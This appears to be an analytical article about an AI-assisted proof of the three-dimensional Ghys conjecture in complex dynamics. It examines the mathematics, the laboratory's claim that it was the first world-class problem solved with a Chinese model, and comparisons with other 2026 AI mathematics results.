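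The example already fits the conjecture. Multiplying on the left by a fixed element adds x̄₀y to the third coordinate, and this term is holomorphic in y because x₀ is constant. Every left translation therefore preserves the complex structure, as the definition of a complex nilmanifold requires. F comes from a symmetry of the group, so it is one of the algebraic maps in the conjecture's conclusion.

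The stable directions are not holomorphic, however. A small stable step t in the y direction is a multiplication on the right:

(x, y, z) · (0, t, 0) = (x, y + t, z + x̄t).

The direction of this step at a point with first coordinate x is (0, 1, x̄), which varies smoothly but not holomorphically with x because of the complex conjugate. Sliding along the stable leaves from y = 0 to y = 1 takes (x, z) to (x, z + x̄). Similarly, ā makes the unstable directions non-holomorphic.

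The conclusion of Theorem 1.3 is therefore false here, and we can see where its proof breaks down. Up to a constant, its bound on the antiholomorphic derivatives after n steps is

(stable factor)ⁿ × (greatest unstable stretching) / (least unstable stretching).

In the stable y direction, each step contracts by a factor of λ⁻¹, while n steps stretch the unstable directions by factors between λⁿ and λ²ⁿ. The bound is λ⁻ⁿ · λ²ⁿ / λⁿ = 1 for every n, so the derivatives need not tend to zero.

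In codimension one, a single stable direction has to offset all the unstable growth in volume, so the bound decays on average. Here the stable factor times the greatest stretching is 0.268 × 13.93, or 3.73 per step. Total volume still does not change, because the a and c directions also shrink.

Zhang suggests extending Theorem 1.2 from tori to infra-nilmanifolds whose direction fields are both holomorphic. This natural next step would not cover maps like F. A proof of the full conjecture needs a way to recognise the standard complex structure even when the direction fields are not holomorphic. No newer paper on the general conjecture seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

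### The size of the advance

Theorem A is the complex counterpart of a 1970 result by Franks and Newhouse, who settled the codimension-one case for real Anosov maps. The general real case, the Anosov–Smale conjecture, is still open 56 years later. Theorem A completes a natural part of the complex problem, but the history of the real case suggests that the rest may still be far off.

In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, Liu (2026) asks mathematicians not to claim major progress on a famous conjecture after solving only a weak variant of it. How much a result matters can depend on which case it settles. In July 2026, for example, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the model Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about polynomial maps, in dimension three and above. According to Liu, experts mostly care about dimension two, which is still open.

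The three-dimensional Ghys conjecture is not a weak variant in this sense. Three was the lowest dimension left open after Ghys's work in 1995, and specialists had tried to prove this case. The laboratory also said clearly that it was announcing the three-dimensional case.

The full conjecture matters partly because it belongs to a wider programme. In the June paper, Zhang presents it as the holomorphic counterpart of a conjecture by Anatole Katok and Ralf Spatzier, who proposed that Anosov maps must be algebraic if they have extra structure in the form of many other maps that commute with them. In the Ghys conjecture, the extra structure is an invariant way to multiply by i.

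Theorem A is a substantial result for specialists. It removes an assumption that had stood for 31 years and determines the complex structure, which Ghys's theorem did not. It is too early to know whether the methods will be useful elsewhere, but the volume argument seems the most likely to be, since it requires no invariant measure and appears twice in the proof for different purposes.

### Where the claim of a first came from

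The claim that this was the first time Chinese scientists had used a Chinese model to solve a world-class problem comes from the laboratory itself. At 10:49 on 15 October, the financial news site 每经网 attributed it to a post on the laboratory's official social-media account. 凤凰网科技 carried the same sentence about an hour later, and by the afternoon it was also in 黄's article, which credits Great Bay University's own account. These reports all repeat one statement, so they are not independent evidence for it.

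The wording of the claim changed as it spread. 赵 (2026) left "first" out of the headline of *国内学者使用国产大模型攻克世界级数学难题*, in the newspaper China Science Daily, and wrote in the text that the newspaper had been told the result was a first. 盛 called the proof China's first such result with a domestic model. Yicai Global credited the model itself. None of them compared the result with earlier candidates or explained what makes a problem world-class.

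### First by Chinese scientists

Chinese scientists had already solved open problems with AI. In April 2026, the Peking University team and its partners published an answer to a question in commutative algebra that D. D. Anderson had posed in 2014. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* describes how their agent Rethlas searched for a proof with essentially no human help. Rethlas used Matlas, the team's search engine for theorems, to find a key technical result in the literature. A second agent, Archon, then checked the proof in Lean.

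A month later, *On some open problems in commutative algebra resolved by Rethlas* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presented proofs or disproofs for eight more problems. Six came from a published list of open problems in commutative ring theory, and two from a survey of another part of algebra. Rethlas wrote the arguments without human intervention, and experts then checked them. Most of the arguments are only about a page long.

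These were real open problems, but they were known mainly to specialists in one branch of algebra. Rethlas also ran on an American model, by default using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 both to write proofs and to check them.

It would therefore be false to say that a Chinese team was the first to solve an open problem with AI, but the laboratory claimed a first only for a Chinese model, which excludes Rethlas. Its claim also does not conflict with the earlier national first that 雷峰网 credited to Peking University, which was for an AI system built in China rather than a language model trained there.

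### First with a Chinese model

The distinction between a system and a model matters because a harness can determine whether an attempt succeeds. Liu, who helped develop Rethlas, compares the same models with and without it. On one problem in combinatorics, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra gave an incomplete answer through its ordinary web interface, while Rethlas, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, found a counterexample in just under five hours. So a team in China can contribute a good deal to a result without training the model.

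Both the model and the harness used to search for the Ghys proof were Chinese. In his declaration, Zhang names an internal version of Intern-S2 and no other model. In his note on the Lean check, he names the agent SHEAF but not the language model behind it, so it is unclear from the note whether that model was also Chinese.

ByteDance's Seed team is another candidate. Its Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition for university students, but those problems already had solutions. In September 2026, the team worked with Guo Shaoming's group at Nankai University on the three-dimensional sticky Kakeya conjecture, a special case of a question about how small a set can be if it contains a line segment in every direction. According to *校企联合完成三维粘性挂谷猜想形式化验证* (2026), a news report on Sina, they formalised an existing result, which means they checked a known proof.

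There is no known earlier solution to a comparable open problem that used a model from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot. One could exist, since it may have received no press coverage and papers do not always name the AI models used.

### First on a "world-class" problem

The claim of a first for China depends on which open problems count, and the laboratory has not defined this. The threshold would have to be low enough to include the Ghys conjecture, which is less famous than the Riemann hypothesis, but high enough to exclude any smaller problems solved earlier with a Chinese model.

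The age of an open problem is a poor guide to how large a step its solution is. 张 (2026) reports in *挑战厄多斯难题，批量解决44个开放数学猜想，“深度思维”用AI探索科研级别数学问题* that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solved nine problems posed by Paul Erdős, two of which had been open for more than 50 years. Some old problems remain open only because few people have worked on them. Liu notes that one Erdős problem that AI solved in January had appeared in a 2012 selection test for the Chinese olympiad team.

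The effort specialists have put into a problem is a better measure of its difficulty. By this measure, the three-dimensional Ghys conjecture, which Avila and Xu had tried to prove, was harder than the known problems that Rethlas had solved by May. The laboratory's claim is therefore plausible if it means the first publicly known proof, made with a Chinese model, of a problem that leading specialists had tried and failed to solve.

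### Comparison with other AI results of 2026

The proof was not a first worldwide. Liu introduces it as another case of AI solving a world-class problem, this time with a Chinese team and model. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture on how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane. Nine mathematicians checked and explained the argument, and Liu reports that many consider it worthy of a top journal. Zhang's proof has not yet had a comparable public assessment.

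The table compares it with four other results.

| Result | Standing of the problem | Part played by people | Lean check | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-dimensional Ghys conjecture, September | Well known in dynamics | Two specialists guided the search | All four main theorems | An 18-page paper and the code |
| Navier–Stokes equations with an outside force, September | Famous throughout mathematics | OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours | About 230,000 lines | The proof and the code |
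| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, October | From specialist questions to famous conjectures | No human authors | About 60 per cent of the groups of results | Manuscripts and code |
| AlphaProof Nexus, October | Nine Erdős problems and 44 conjectures about number sequences | The system searched on its own | Part of the search itself | A paper in *Science* |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Perhaps the most famous in mathematics | Alpöge worked with Claude | About 17 million lines | The code and a short note |

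The Ghys conjecture is much less famous than the Navier–Stokes problem or the Riemann hypothesis. Its Lean formalisation has more than twice as many lines as OpenAI's for Navier–Stokes, so the amount of code is not a measure of a problem's fame.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result also concerned one version of its problem, in which an outside force can act on the fluid. Liu distinguishes this from the version without a force. On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a proof for the version without a force, produced with a great deal of help from AI. The proof comes with about 600,000 lines of Lean, but when Liu wrote, they had not released its numerical part, so others could not yet check the whole argument. Critics had also questioned whether OpenAI's formal statement matched the informal one, an objection nobody has raised to the Ghys formalisation.

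OpenAI's 722 manuscripts differ most in scale. They form 372 groups of related results in 17 fields and came from about 4,000 attempted problems. 机器之心's *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (2026) picks out a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis, which excludes zeros of the zeta function whose real part is greater than 7/8. That result came with a Lean proof, but other prominent results, including some on the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture about elliptic curves, did not.

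A Lean proof matters more when nobody has read the paper closely. OSVerify, an agent that looks for errors in written proofs, found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints that Liu lists. OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts within days. The release is at least easy to follow, because the files are in a public repository that keeps successive versions, so *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of AI in formal mathematics, can cite the exact version of a manuscript it discusses.

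Zhang's proof needed more expert guidance than most of these results, but it is easier to learn from because one specialist wrote it, checked it and can answer questions about it. For the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians initially received millions of lines of code and a short explanation, and they have to work out the ideas from those.

The laboratory has disclosed less than Google DeepMind or OpenAI about how often its system fails. Google DeepMind reported solving nine of the 353 Erdős problems it tried, or about 2.5 per cent, and 44 of 492 conjectures about number sequences, or about 9 per cent. OpenAI gave an approximate number of attempts. No public account gives such figures for the tests of Intern-S2 in late July. The Ghys proof shows what the system can achieve on one problem with expert help, but without those figures outsiders cannot estimate how likely it is to solve another.
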